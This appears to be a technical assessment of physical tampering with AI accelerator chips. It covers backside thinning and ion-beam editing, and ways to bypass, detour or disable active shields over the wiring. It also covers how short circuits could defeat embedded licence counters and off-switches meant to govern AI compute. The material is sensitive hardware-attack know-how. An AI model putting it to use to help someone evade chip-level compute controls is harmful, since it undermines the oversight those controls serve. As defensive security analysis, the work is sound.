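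Chip companies already edit their own products from the backside. Haimson's *Low kV Backside Circuit Edit Workflow* describes backside editing with a low-energy ion beam at Annapurna Labs, on chips made with advanced processes. Annapurna designs Amazon's Trainium AI accelerators, but the edited chips may have been other products.

### What thinning does to a hot chip

A plate's stiffness varies with the cube of its thickness, so a die ground to a tenth of its original thickness bends a thousand times more easily. The solder bumps and the resin around them give it some support, but they also pull on it when it heats up, because the package and the silicon expand by different amounts.

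Heat is the larger worry on an accelerator. The temperature drop across a layer of thickness $t$ and thermal conductivity $k$ is

$$\Delta T = \frac{q\,t}{k},$$

where $q$ is the heat flowing through each unit of area. Suppose a die of 800 square millimetres gives off 700 watts, so that $q$ is about 875,000 watts per square metre. Silicon conducts 140 watts per metre per degree, a value from Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers*. The full 775 micrometres of silicon therefore cost only about 5 °C. Air conducts about 0.026, so a gap of a single micrometre between die and cooler would cost 34 °C.

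Thinning the silicon evenly therefore does little to hinder heat flowing straight to the cooler, provided the attacker restores good contact with it. It does hinder heat from spreading sideways away from busy circuits. The closest published figures come from simulations of backside power delivery, which also removes nearly all the original silicon. Semiconductor Engineering reports that in simulations by the research institute imec, parts of a server processor ran up to 14 °C hotter, partly because of an extra bonding layer that an attacker's chip wouldn't have.

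An attacker can instead dig a pit over the target and leave the rest of the die at full thickness. The die keeps most of its strength, but the cooler no longer touches the bottom of the pit. A wide pit 700 micrometres deep, filled with thermal paste that conducts 5 watts per metre per degree, would raise the temperature beneath it by more than 120 °C at the assumed heat flow. A narrow pit would raise it far less because heat would escape sideways. The chip would probably survive one pit over an isolated, low-power security circuit. If security circuits are scattered among the computing circuits, the attacker must either dig many pits in the hottest parts of the die or thin all of it. Running the accelerator more slowly would reduce the heat, but also the computing power the attacker wants.

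### How researchers rate the back, and what they propose

Published assessments have agreed for years that the back of a secure chip is less protected than the front. CEA's *Shielding chip backsides from physical attacks* (2017) described the back as a favourite target because attackers could avoid the protection on the front. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) made the same comparison. *Special session* (Amini, Bartels and colleagues, 2021) reviewed two decades of work in which attacks through the back had bypassed protection and extracted secrets. In 2024 Mosavirik and Tajik wrote that few countermeasures existed and none were commercially available.

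These assessments aren't fully independent. Tajik took part in both the 2021 review and the 2024 paper, and CEA, a French research organisation, was presenting its own shield. They also mostly discuss attacks that steal keys from chips, which is easier than altering an accelerator that must afterwards run at full power. Still, anyone can confirm from a cross-section that a conventional flip-chip die has no wiring on its back to detect an intruder.

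CEA's shield supplies such wiring with a metal track that winds across the back of the die between two polymer layers, one of them opaque to infrared. Vertical conductors through the die connect the track to circuits on the front that detect a break. According to *A Novel Structure for Backside Protection Against Physical Attacks on Secure Chips*, the design also includes weak points that make the die break if someone thins it. Both ideas suit a smart card better than an accelerator. Ordinary polymers conduct about 0.2 watts per metre per degree, so every ten micrometres of polymer would add roughly 44 °C at the heat flow used above. Deliberate weak points are also risky in a large die that heats and cools with every job.

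Miki and colleagues buried a winding copper track in the silicon, where it shouldn't trap much heat. A small current flows through the track, and a detector made of three transistors and a latch raises an alarm if the current stops. The copper also blocks laser light. The lines are 15 micrometres wide and 10 micrometres apart, in silicon 40 micrometres thick. At an aspect ratio of 20 to 1, an ion-beam hole through that silicon need be only 2 micrometres wide, so it would fit easily between two lines. Unless a later version has much finer lines, the design is more convincing against grinding and lasers than against a careful edit. The detector also needs power. Miki and colleagues argue that the attacks they consider need a running chip, which would detect the broken track when it started. But an attacker making a permanent edit can work with the power off and repair the track before switching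 the chip on. Miki and colleagues added a dummy track beside the real one so that a crude repair touching both would set off the alarm.

A coating on the back of the chip can replace the track. Amini, Beyreuther and colleagues (2018), in *IC security and quality improvement by protection of chip backside*, used layers of titanium and titanium oxide whose reflectivity depends on the angle of the light. One junction in the chip emits light, others measure the reflection, and damage to the coating changes the measurement. The coating should barely impede cooling because optical coatings are thin, but a small hole away from the light paths might go undetected.

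Mosavirik and Tajik tried to detect the removal of the cooler, before the attacker reaches the silicon. A circuit on the chip draws current at a range of frequencies and measures how the supply voltage responds, which gives the impedance of the power network. Removing the fan, the fins or the heat spreader measurably changed that impedance, as did switching off the fan. Repeated measurements on the untouched board differed by at most about 0.002 ohms at room temperature. The method is attractive for accelerators because it needs no new manufacturing step, but a failed fan or a routine cooler replacement could look like an attack. It also works only while the chip has power, so an attacker who edits the chip unpowered and then refits a matching cooler might restore an acceptable reading.

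*iPROBE V2*, by Gao, Wang and colleagues, leaves the back of the chip bare and puts shield wires in the ordinary metal layers, above and below the wires that need protection. If a hole cuts a shield wire, a comparator detects that the wire's signal no longer matches a copy. This design reduced the area open to an attacker by nearly 80 per cent. But guarding the back as well weakened the protection of the front, because the layers were too crowded for both shields to be in their best positions.

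| Defence | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shield wires inside the metal layers (Gao and colleagues) | simulated | layout of an encryption circuit in a 32 nm library; 1.9% more area, 7.2% more power |
| Track between polymers, with weak points (CEA) | built | prototypes withstood chemical, ion-beam and laser attacks, by CEA's own account |
| Buried copper track (Miki and colleagues) | built | 130 nm test chip; 0.0025% larger |
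| Reflective coating (Amini and colleagues) | built | *Assessment of a Chip Backside Protection* reports making and evaluating a protective layer of this kind |
| Impedance monitoring (Mosavirik and Tajik) | built | programmed into a commercial 16 nm AMD chip; 110 measurements per step, at −5 to 45 °C |

None of these tests used a chip with the size and heat output of an AI accelerator. An assessor evaluating a claim that an accelerator has backside protection should ask for test results from that product.

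### Backside power delivery turns the chip over

Manufacturers are now covering the open side for reasons unrelated to security. In Intel's version of backside power delivery, as Semiconductor Engineering describes it, the factory builds the transistors and the front wiring, then bonds the front to a second piece of silicon, the carrier. It grinds the original silicon from more than 700 micrometres down to between 1 and 3, and adds power wiring to the exposed back. The finished die sits the other way up in its package, so the layers from the cooler down are the carrier, the front wiring, the transistors and the power wiring, which lies next to the bumps.

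The names "front" and "back" can therefore mislead an assessor. An attacker who removes the cooler and the carrier from such a chip reaches the top of the front wiring, which an ordinary flip-chip package hides. Power can still come in through the bumps on the far side, so the chip may be able to run during the attack. A shield over the front wiring is again an obstacle, although it was irrelevant to an attacker coming through the back of an older chip.

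Thinning the chip down to the transistors no longer works because it would destroy the power connections, so a circuit-edit tool has to open a small window instead, according to Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution*. Kirby and Gu's *Failure analysis on advanced logic devices* (2024) says that the power wiring blocks laser light and makes the transistors effectively unreachable from the back without ion-beam preparation. Both documents come from Thermo Fisher, which sells the tools they recommend, so their claims need some caution, but chip makers report the same difficulty. Intel said that many debugging techniques "had to be redeveloped" for its test chip. Its designers had planted errors in the chip without telling the team that checked it, and the team found them.

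By November 2025 Intel had a complete replacement, a fault-finding process that combines new probes, new ways of preparing the die and better electrical diagnosis (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025, *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery*). But the chair of a neighbouring session on probing still listed backside power among the field's current challenges, according to *ISTFA 2025 Focused Ion Beam (FIB) User Group*, published in Electronic Device Failure Analysis in February 2026.

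### How chip makers are getting back in

Electron beams are the main replacement for lasers. They can read voltages on exposed wires, and Kirby and Gu credit them with ten times the resolution of optical tools. *E-Beaming Probing and E-beam-Assisted Devices Alteration (EADA) for Fault Isolation in PowerVia* (Huening, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes using them on Intel's version of backside power, and *Die Level Fault Isolation* (Ke, Tsai and Lin, 2025) describes using them on a device on TSMC's A16. The patent application *INSPECTION APPARATUS AND METHOD* proposes working from the front because power lines and packaging block the back.

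An electron beam needs a clear line of sight to its target, and according to *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data*, its usefulness depends on whether an ion beam can open a suitable hole. The chip must also be in a vacuum, where a fan can't cool it. An attacker could still use an electron beam to study an accelerator at low power, but would need a much more elaborate laboratory than someone shining a laser through bare silicon.

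Heat is a rougher guide. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) used a thermal camera to locate a fault in a 2 nm chip with backside power, then removed material through the power wiring to reach the transistor layer. So it is possible to get through the wiring, but this was failure analysis, in which engineers, unlike an attacker, can sacrifice the chip once they have found the fault.

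X-rays can reach a chip's circuits without a hole. *X‑Ray Assisted Device Alteration for 3DIC with Gate‑All‑Around Transistors*, a conference paper from October 2026, describes using a beam about 1.6 micrometres wide to trace a fault to particular circuit cells in an advanced chip with backside power. The X-rays slow transistors down, and the effect accumulates with the dose. An attacker might try to use this as a crude way to damage a chip. But on Intel 18A, where the gate pitch is 50 nanometres and rows of cells are 180 nanometres high, a beam that wide would cover more than 200 gate positions at once. It would slow a patch of circuitry without rewiring it, and whether that unlocked anything would depend on how the security circuit fails.

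Backside power therefore takes away an attacker's cheapest way of studying a chip, and for now it makes editing harder too. How long this protection will last is uncertain. Thermo Fisher staff worked on both the Intel and the TSMC electron-beam projects, so the methods are reaching a company that sells tools to other laboratories. Electronics360 suggests that designers may add access points to the package for debugging, which an attacker could also use if the maker left them enabled.

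The new wiring can also create easy targets. Intel moves its coarse wires to the back, and specialists told Semiconductor Engineering that clocks and other long-distance signals could move there too. A clock that drives many security blocks would be a much larger target there than on the finest front layers, although the attacker would have to reach it from the bump side.

### Which accelerators have it

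You can tell which side of a TSMC-made accelerator is exposed from the process used to make it. Chips made on processes before A16, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, have the conventional open back. The press has reported that Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses a 3 nm process, and AMD has announced 2 nm computing dies for its MI400 series, so neither should have power wiring on the back.

Intel's 18A is in high-volume production with backside power. *They Routed Power Through the Back of the Chip*, by the blogger plasmon, names Panther Lake, a PC processor, as the product that introduced it. Intel is marketing a variant, 18A-P, for graphics processors and AI accelerators, but Intel's technical brief of June 2026 doesn't name an accelerator that uses it. Samsung plans to introduce backside power at 2 nm. For any chip from Intel or Samsung, the assessor should ask for the exact process variant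 and a cross-section, because "2 nm" alone isn't enough to determine which way up the die sits.

Accelerators with an open back will also remain in use after newer designs close it, so anyone writing a rule for accelerators already installed has to assume the back is open.

### What stacked dies hide

High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that accelerators use, usually sits beside the computing die and covers only its own bottom die. The back of the computing die is as exposed as it would be without the memory, so the number of memory stacks in a product description doesn't indicate how well the computing circuits are protected.

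Stacking one logic die on another hides the lower one. The upper die's metal blocks infrared light, and an ion beam would have to pass through circuits that the attacker probably wants to keep. An attacker who removed the upper die would then have to restore a great many tiny connections. Tech Design Forum's *Backside metal defends against IR drop and side-channel attacks* reports that Japanese researchers saw a security benefit in combining such stacks with metal on the back. *3-D CMOS Chip Stacking for Security ICs* (Monta, Sonoda and colleagues, 2021) describes this approach in detail.

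Cooling limits how much an accelerator can gain from this. Heat from the lower die has to cross every die above it, so designers have good reason to put the hottest circuits on top, next to the cooler. AMD's MI300 accelerators, for example, have computing dies above dies that handle memory and communication. Security blocks scattered among the computing circuits would then sit in the exposed upper dies. Designers could move the authorisation logic into the lower die, but the connection carrying its decision upwards would still end in a die the attacker can reach.

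The lower die is not completely out of reach either. The 2026 X-ray paper reports disturbing a working base die through a realistic stack, although it took longer exposures to get a comparable response. Engineers are also using ion beams to inspect faults inside large packages. At the 2025 user group meeting, Bernice Zee of AMD described the wider and deeper trenches this requires and the uneven surfaces that mixed materials leave behind. Inspecting faults is much easier than cutting one wire in a buried die and keeping the whole stack working.

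## Testing whether a shield over the wiring can be avoided

A shield over the front wiring matters on chips with backside power delivery and on any other chip that an attacker approaches from the wired side.

The usual design is an active shield, a mesh of wires over the circuit, normally in the topmost metal layer. Wang, Shi and colleagues explain how it works in *Probing Assessment Framework and Evaluation of Antiprobing Solutions* (2019). A generator on the chip sends a digital pattern through the mesh and a copy along wires lower down. A comparator at the far end compares the two. If a hole has cut a mesh wire, the patterns no longer match, and the comparator raises an alarm that makes the chip erase its secrets or stop producing them.

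Attackers have already beaten such shields on real products, and they have three ways of doing it:

- **Bypass:** the attacker mills a hole narrow enough to pass between the mesh wires.
- **Detour:** the attacker joins two points of the mesh that carry the same signal, then removes the section between them.
- **Disabling:** the attacker edits the circuit that generates the pattern, compares it or acts on the alarm.

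A bypass needs a fine tool, while a detour works with a coarser one but takes longer. To disable the shield, the attacker must understand the design.

Wang and colleagues, who work at the University of Florida, propose a way of combining these into one rating. The assessor lists every step that an attack needs and, for each step $i$, every known technique $j$ with the time $t_{ij}$ that it takes. The protection is the sum of the quickest choices:

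$$T = \sum_i \min_j t_{ij}$$

To rate a less well-equipped attacker, the assessor removes the techniques that need equipment the attacker lacks and recalculates the total. On this view, a mesh too dense to bypass adds only as much time as a detour or an edit to the checking circuit would take. The Florida group developed measures for bypasses and detours but left disabling the shield for later work. Its results can therefore identify a weak shield, but a shield that does well on these measures could still be easy to disable.

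### How wide the hole is

If the target lies at depth $h$ below the mesh and the tool achieves an aspect ratio $R$, the hole is about

$$d = \frac{h}{R}$$

wide where it passes the mesh. A target 5 micrometres down and a ratio of 10 give a hole of 0.5 micrometres. This treats the hole as a cone with its point on the target. A real hole also needs a floor wide enough to touch or cut the wire, so it will be somewhat wider.

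Whether 0.5 micrometres is narrow enough depends on the mesh. Suppose again that wires and gaps each take up half the pitch $p$. A hole centred in a gap touches neither wire as long as $d < p/2$. If the alarm responds only to a severed wire, the hole can be wider, because a partly cut wire still carries a signal. The hole severs nothing until it reaches the far edges of both wires, at $d = 3p/2$. For a given hole size, the pitch must therefore be three times smaller to guarantee that a wire is severed than to guarantee that one is touched.

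| Aspect ratio | Hole width at a mesh 5 µm above the target | Pitch below which the hole must touch a wire | Pitch below which it must sever one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 2.2 µm | 4.3 µm | 1.4 µm |
| 10 | 0.5 µm | 1 µm | 0.33 µm |
| 20 | 0.25 µm | 0.5 µm | 0.17 µm |
| 30 | 0.17 µm | 0.33 µm | 0.11 µm |

The choice of aspect ratio matters as much as the choice of mesh. *A Physical Design Flow Against Front-Side Probing Attacks by Internal Shielding* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) puts the limit for milling at about 30 on a modern machine but tests shields only up to 10, because a probing attacker has to fill the hole with metal to bring the signal to the surface, and the metal can't reach the bottom of a narrower hole. An attacker who only wants to cut a wire doesn't have to fill the hole, so a shield that passes at 10 may fail against that attacker. An assessor should test for this attack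 at the milling limit, which is 20 according to EAG and 30 according to this paper.

On the accelerator with a 4-micrometre pitch at the top, a mesh in the top layer would have gaps of 2 micrometres. At a depth-to-width ratio of 10, a hole reaching the lowest wires, 10 micrometres down, would be 1 micrometre wide and would fit through a gap with half a micrometre to spare on either side. A finer mesh has to go in a lower layer, but the hole needed to reach the target from there is also narrower. Whether the hole fits depends on the depth from the mesh to the target divided by the mesh's pitch, and both shrink towards the bottom of the stack.

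Gao, Rahman and colleagues, in *iPROBE*, show how this works out layer by layer. They calculate the highest aspect ratio that a shield can keep out:

$$R_{\max} = \frac{h}{P - W - 2M - 2S}$$

Here $P$ is the pitch of the shield wires and $W$ is their width. $M$ is an allowance for manufacturing variation, typically a tenth of the wire's width, and $S$ is the clearance the attacker leaves on each side to avoid disturbing the signal. The table gives the results for a sensitive wire on the third metal layer, using a 32 nm design library from the software company Synopsys. The last column accounts for crowding, since a real layout often has no room for as many shield wires as the rules allow.

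| Shield on layer | Highest ratio kept out, ideal | Highest ratio kept out, real layout |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| 7 | 2.55 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 5.42 | 5.42 |
| 5 | 3.61 | 2.53 |
| 4 | 4.41 | 4.27 |

A shield on a middle layer protects best, but a tool with a ratio of 10 could bypass every shield in the table. The formula also overstates the protection, because it assumes the attacker keeps a careful distance from the shield wires. When Gao and colleagues added a second shield underneath to guard the back, the figure for layer 6 dropped from 5.42 to 2.97.

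$R_{\max}$ shows only whether a hole fits somewhere, so the Florida group calculates a target wire's exposed area, which is how much of it an attacker can reach. Software marks a forbidden zone around each wire above the target, where a hole centred in the zone would trip the alarm. It then projects the zones onto the target, and the part they leave uncovered is the exposed area.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to the layout of a small processor system. The data-bus wires were longer than the wires carrying encryption keys and ran mostly on the top three layers, so far more of their area was exposed. This supports keeping the wires that carry permission signals short and on low layers when the threat comes from the front. The best shield the team tried, two crossed layers in the middle of the stack, still left considerable area exposed.

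### What tilting the hole changes

The discussion so far has assumed that the hole goes straight down. In *A Comprehensive Analysis on Vulnerability of Active Shields to Tilted Microprobing Attacks*, Shi, Wang and colleagues analyzed holes made at an angle. A slanted hole enters the top of a mesh wire at one place and leaves the bottom at another, so it removes the wire's full thickness only in a narrow strip. The corners that remain can still carry the signal.

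Let $\theta$ be the tilt from the vertical, $t$ the thickness of the mesh wires and $h$ the depth from their top surface to the target. The cone's half-angle $\alpha$ follows from the aspect ratio, since $\tan\alpha = 1/(2R)$. If the hole leans across the wires by more than $\alpha$, their result amounts to a severed width of

$$w = (h - t)\tan(\theta + \alpha) - h\tan(\theta - \alpha).$$

Any mesh wire wider than $w$ survives. The next table applies the model to a target 5 micrometres down, a ratio of 10 and mesh wires 1 micrometre thick.

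| Tilt from vertical | Severed width, tilted across the wires | Tilted diagonally | Tilted along the wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.40 µm | 0.40 µm | 0.40 µm |
| 10° | 0.29 µm | 0.34 µm | 0.41 µm |
| 20° | 0.14 µm | 0.24 µm | 0.43 µm |
| 30° | 0.02 µm | 0.15 µm | 0.46 µm |

Tilting the hole 20 degrees across the wires reduces the severed width by almost two-thirds, so a mesh that seems safe when calculated for a vertical hole may not be. But at 30 degrees the hole also moves almost 3 micrometres sideways on its way down, so the attacker cuts through more wiring that the chip may need.

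Adding a second layer of mesh at right angles to the first reduces the advantage of tilting the hole but doesn't remove it. A hole that leans across the wires in one layer leans along those in the other. Shi and colleagues go too far in concluding that such a shield isn't vulnerable to tilting because the severed width grows steadily as the hole turns away from the straight-across direction. A diagonal hole lies halfway between the two directions for both layers, and in the example it severs 0.24 micrometres at 20 degrees, well below the 0.40 of a vertical hole. The attacker does have to find a spot where the gaps in both layers line up with the target, which is harder than getting past one layer.

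Two parallel layers with one offset by half a pitch do well against vertical holes, since each wire covers a gap. Shi and colleagues found that such a shield may protect no better than its best single layer against tilted holes. At some angles, three layers did worse than two because the designers had optimised the three-layer offsets for vertical holes. All these results were calculated from a 90 nm design library, without milling a chip.

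### Detours, and what the pattern can prevent

The amount of rewiring needed for a detour depends on the layout of the mesh. In the simplest shield, one wire winds back and forth over the circuit, and neighbouring runs carry the same signal. Wang and colleagues calculate that an attacker needs two short links, totalling two pitches in length, to clear a square three pitches on a side. If the mesh consists of separate parallel wires, the same opening takes three links, six vertical connections and 14 pitches of new wire. A two-layer mesh takes about five times as much new wire as a single layer of parallel wires.

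These figures are lengths rather than times, and they are short. On a mesh with a pitch of 1 micrometre, 14 pitches is 14 micrometres of new conductor. The length needed also rises with the size of the opening, roughly in proportion to its area for parallel wires. In the test layout, the compact group of key wires took the least new conductor to uncover and the sprawling data bus took the most, the reverse of the result for bypasses. Small security blocks are therefore well suited to detours, although the attacker would need one for each block.

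If the mesh always carries the same pattern, an attacker who has learned it can feed the comparator a copy from elsewhere and cut away as much of the mesh as needed. Sending random values instead makes forgery harder. The strongest version generates them with a cipher, so nobody without the key can predict the next one. Researchers have built shields of this kind in 65 nm test chips, and *iPROBE-O*, by Gao and Forte, describes one that uses a small cipher called Simon.

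Random active shields also randomise the route, tangling the wires across two layers to hide which wire goes where. Wang and colleagues point out that this deters only attackers who don't know the layout. Someone with many identical accelerators can take one apart to learn the layout and use it against the rest, unless the manufacturer varies the layout from chip to chip.

A cipher doesn't help against the other methods. A detour carries whatever signal the shield sends, predictable or not, and a hole between the wires doesn't change the signal. An edit that makes the comparator always report a match also works just as well. The abstract of *Robust Secure Shield Architecture for Detection and Protection Against Invasive Attacks* describes cipher-based shields as strong protection against circuit editing. That is fair for forged signals but too generous if it includes detours.

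According to the same abstract, cipher-based shields can't detect the electrical load of a probe. Analogue shields can, because they measure a property of the wires, such as capacitance or delay, that changes when a probe touches one. They also take up less area, and some detect a probe that comes from the back. But capacitance and delay also vary from chip to chip and with temperature and noise, so the designer has to balance missed attacks against false alarms. This is harder on an accelerator that heats and cools with every job. An attacker can also disable the measuring circuit by editing the chip.

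Another kind of sensor detects the ion beam itself. The beam leaves electric charge on the chip's surface while the operator looks for the target, and a sensitive detector can store a trace of this charge and report it when the chip next starts. Wang and colleagues note that the attacker may be able to restore the charge before switching the chip on, and that nobody has thoroughly studied how noise and temperature affect the sensor.

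| Design | What it makes harder | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | careless milling | forged signals, narrow holes, detours, edits to the checker |
| Random routing | finding equivalent points on an unknown layout | the same methods, once the attacker knows the layout |
| Cipher-generated pattern | forged signals | narrow holes, detours, edits to the checker |
| Analogue sensing | attaching a probe | edits to the measuring circuit |
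| Internal shielding | narrow holes and detours | fine tools at exposed spots, edits to the checker |

### Using the chip's own wires as the shield

Internal shielding, the last design in the table, is the Florida group's proposal. It needs no separate mesh or pattern generator. Software picks signals that the chip already uses and routes them over the sensitive wires, and a comparator checks each one against a copy routed lower down. Suitable signals switch often and unpredictably, carry no secrets, are hard to control from outside and can tolerate the delay of a longer route. In the basic version, the shield signals run on layer 6 of nine, while the sensitive wires and the comparator stay on layer 4 or below. An attacker has to get through the three layers of working wiring above the shield before reaching it.

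The best-known result comes from *A Physical Design Flow against Front-side Probing Attacks by Internal Shielding* by Wang, Shi and colleagues, an earlier and shorter paper than the 2019 one of almost the same name. They applied the method to modules for AES and DES, two standard encryption algorithms, and reported that it reduced the exposed area on the critical wires by 90 per cent and increased chip area by 5 per cent. They calculated these figures from layouts drawn with the 32 nm library, without attacking a chip.

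The 90 per cent also applies only to an aspect ratio of 1, a hole as wide as it is deep. Against the most advanced tool they considered, the reduction was 78 per cent for AES and 55 per cent for DES. A conventional shield on the top layer did much worse and reduced the exposed area by less than 18 per cent. Power and wiring grew by more than area did:

| Module | Area | Power | Wiring | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
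| AES | +2.3% | +5.9% | +16.9% | +6.0% |
| DES | +4.7% | +15.2% | +39.6% | none |

The 2019 paper reports smaller exposed areas than the earlier one, partly because it counts more holes as detected. With internal shields, the exposed area fell to zero for aspect ratios below 5. At a ratio of 10, about 5 per cent remained exposed with one shield layer and 2 per cent with two, against roughly 40 per cent with a conventional shield. The earlier paper counted a hole as detected only if it severed a shield wire. The 2019 paper also counts a hole that comes too close to a wire, arguing that the change in capacitance could delay the signal and that attackers would leave a safety margin anyway, though a bolder attacker might not. A designer who quotes an exposed area should say which rule it assumes, since requiring a complete cut is the stricter test.

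Gao and colleagues had a test chip made in a 65 nm process, with one protected AES module and one unprotected. They milled holes to the same six wires in each. Images showed that the holes in the protected module hit shield wires, and the team concluded that the comparators on a running chip should detect this. They didn't report running the chip to check.

The trial was also an easy test for the shield. The six wires had little exposed area in the protected layout, so they weren't a fair sample of its weak spots. The tool's aspect ratio was about 2.3, well below the 5.42 that a layer-6 shield can block according to the group's own figures for the 32 nm library. The trial supports the geometry, but it is weak evidence of how the shield would fare against an attacker who targets the most exposed wire with a tool whose ratio is 10 or 20.

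The first internal shields used parallel wires, which makes them vulnerable to holes milled at an angle. Gao and Forte therefore crossed the shield wires on two internal layers and reported up to 80 per cent less exposed area, while adding less than 3 per cent to timing and area. Crossed shields crowd the middle of the stack, so their software leaves a strip of free space around the sensitive circuits and removes some shield wires if the layout still doesn't fit.

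### What a shield would cost on an accelerator

In 2016 Shi and colleagues called the cost of covering a chip with layers of mesh prohibitive. In *iPROBE*, an account of the same Florida project, Wang, Covic and colleagues put the overhead of a conventional active shield at 402 per cent more area and 440 per cent more power, compared with about 1 per cent more area for their own designs.

Those percentages don't apply to an accelerator. They are large because the pattern generator and its supporting circuits are several times bigger than the small encryption module they protect. The same generator would be negligible on an 800-square-millimetre die.

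The wiring is the part of the shield that grows with the die. A mesh with a pitch of 1 micrometre over a die of 26 by 33 millimetres would have 26,000 parallel wires, totalling about 860 metres. At a typical capacitance of 0.2 picofarads per millimetre and a supply of 0.75 volts, sending random values through all of them a billion times a second would take about 24 watts. Sending values only a million times a second would take negligible power, and a permanent edit would still be present at the next check.

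The loss of a metal layer is harder to avoid, since a conventional shield fills at least one. In an ordinary accelerator the top layers distribute power, and a chip that draws 700 watts at 0.75 volts needs more than 900 amperes. If the shield replaces one of those layers, the remaining layers have to carry the same current, which wastes more power as heat and makes the voltage drop more under load. Putting the shield in a lower layer takes space from signal wiring instead. Chips with backside power delivery have more room on the front, but their designers will want that room for signals too.

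Covering only the security blocks takes much less area. If the blocks occupied 1 per cent of the die and internal shielding made each 5 per cent larger, the die would grow by 0.05 per cent. The extra wiring would be a bigger problem. The early Florida designs needed 17 to 40 per cent more wiring, which would have to go in the middle layers that the neighbouring computing circuits already fill. The Florida group tested encryption modules and a small processor system, so its results don't show whether thousands of shielded blocks would fit into an accelerator.

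### Reading a secret and changing behaviour

In nearly all of this work, the attacker wants to read a key. An accelerator's owner may instead want to make the chip run without a licence, and a shield designed to stop probing protects less well against that.

One reason lies in how the Florida software decides which wires to cover. It gives each wire $i$ a score,

$$f_{TS}(i) = \frac{f_{IL}(i)}{f_{PD}(i) + 1},$$

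where $f_{IL}$ measures how much of the secret an attacker could learn from the wire and $f_{PD}$ how hard it is to make the secret show up there. A wire that only tells the computing circuits whether the licence is valid reveals nothing about the key. It could score zero and get no deliberate cover, although it may be the most valuable wire on the chip to alter. The designer can add such wires to the list by hand. Wang and colleagues tried something similar with wires that fault attacks commonly target, and the cost in timing, power and area stayed below 6 per cent.

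A small exposed area is also less reassuring when an attacker needs only one wire. In the 2019 tests, at a ratio of 10, the two-layer shield fully covered half of the critical wires in the AES module and 60 per cent in DES. The paper argues that this still protects a long key, since an attacker who reads half the bits has to guess the rest. That argument does not apply to a permission signal if cutting or forcing it at one exposed point unlocks the block.

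A probe has to stay in place while the chip runs and the shield checks itself, but an attacker making a permanent edit can cut through the mesh with the power off and repair it afterwards, as with the track on the back of the die. The repaired mesh will then pass a comparator that checks only digital values. An analogue shield might detect the poorer metal in the repair, but it was built to detect an attached probe, and none remains.

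Erasing a key in response to an alarm defeats an attacker trying to read it, but it stops an unlicensed accelerator only if the computing circuits can't run without that key. The Florida designs protect the comparator by placing it under the shield, and its output needs the same protection all the way to the circuits that act on it. If the alarm travels as a single "stop" signal and the chip runs whenever that signal is absent, cutting one wire disables the alarms from every shield on the die.

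## Making a short circuit lock the chip

A chip that runs only while it receives a signal on a "run" wire is safer against wire cutting than one that stops when it receives a signal on a "stop" wire. But an attacker can keep it running permanently by connecting the "run" wire to the power supply. The crudest way to attempt this would be to smear solder or another conductor over the whole security circuit and connect it to the supply.

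Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes the kind of circuit such an attack would target. Each accelerator would contain thousands of security blocks, each with a counter that stores a usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence and falls by one with every operation the block authorises. At zero, the block halts the computing circuit it controls. If a high voltage stands for a 1, a short that ties every wire of the counter to the supply would hold the counter at its largest possible number, so it would never reach zero. A short to ground would hold it at zero and lock the block.

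### Where a coarse short can reach

A blob of solder 100 micrometres wide, the size of a conventional bump, would span 2,500 wires at a pitch of 40 nanometres, or more than 4,300 on the finest layer of TSMC's N3E. It would also cover about twenty times the area of the security block, and most of the area it covered would be computing circuits that the attacker wants to keep. Petrie estimates that a block has 40,000 transistors, one two-millionth of the number in an accelerator with 80 billion. On a die of 800 square millimetres with evenly packed transistors, the block would fill a square 20 micrometres on a side.

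In practice the solder wouldn't touch any of those wires. The hard insulator over the wiring has openings only at the bumps, and solder doesn't bond to the insulator. If the attacker scraped it away, the solder would first touch the thick upper wires, most of which carry supply and ground. Connecting supply to ground draws a large current without forcing any signal. On the back of a flip-chip die, the solder would land on bulk silicon, hundreds of micrometres from the circuits.

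Coarse shorts do matter at the bumps, the package contacts and the circuit board, where connections are tens of micrometres to a millimetre apart. If a separate security chip sends the accelerator a "run" signal across the board, one soldered wire can replace that signal. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that a protective part added after manufacture may be easier to decouple. They consider signals that stay inside the chip much harder to modify. Petrie's security blocks exchange only challenges and signed licences with the outside. A short on those connections stops new licences from arriving, so the allowance runs out and the block locks.

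One of Petrie's variants is more exposed. To make each challenge unique, it counts used licences in antifuses, one-time memory cells that a high voltage connects permanently. That voltage comes from a source outside the block, which several blocks would probably share, and Petrie acknowledges that an attacker might disable it. The count would then stop advancing, and unless the block checked that each write had succeeded, it would repeat the challenge and accept an old licence. A coarse short can reach this shared source if the high voltage enters the chip through a bump.

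Inside the chip, the realistic way to make a coarse short is to deposit a patch of metal with a FIB. A counter is probably only a few micrometres across, so an attacker who got through the layers above could cover it with a patch placed to within about a micrometre, whereas editing a single wire on the finest layer requires accuracy of a few nanometres. On a conventional chip, supply and ground lines alternate among the lowest wires, roughly 200 nanometres apart, so a patch that size would also join supply to ground and probably burn out. Backside power delivery removes this accidental protection by moving those lines to the other side of the transistors, so the designer has to make the security block lock when someone shorts its wires.

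### Requiring two wires to differ

One way to do this is to carry the permission on two wires and accept it only when they hold opposite values. The table compares the two arrangements.

| Change to the wiring | One wire, high means "run" | Two wires, 10 means "run" |
|---|---|---|
| Everything tied to the supply | runs | 11, invalid |
| Everything tied to ground | stops | 00, invalid |
| The two wires joined to each other | does not apply | 11 or 00, invalid |
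| One wire tied to the supply, the other to ground | does not apply | runs, if the attacker chose the right wire for each |

Reversing the single wire, so that low means "run", only changes which supply line the attacker needs. With two wires, no single blob can produce the "run" signal, whatever it touches. The attacker has to connect opposite supplies to two wires that may be only tens of nanometres apart.

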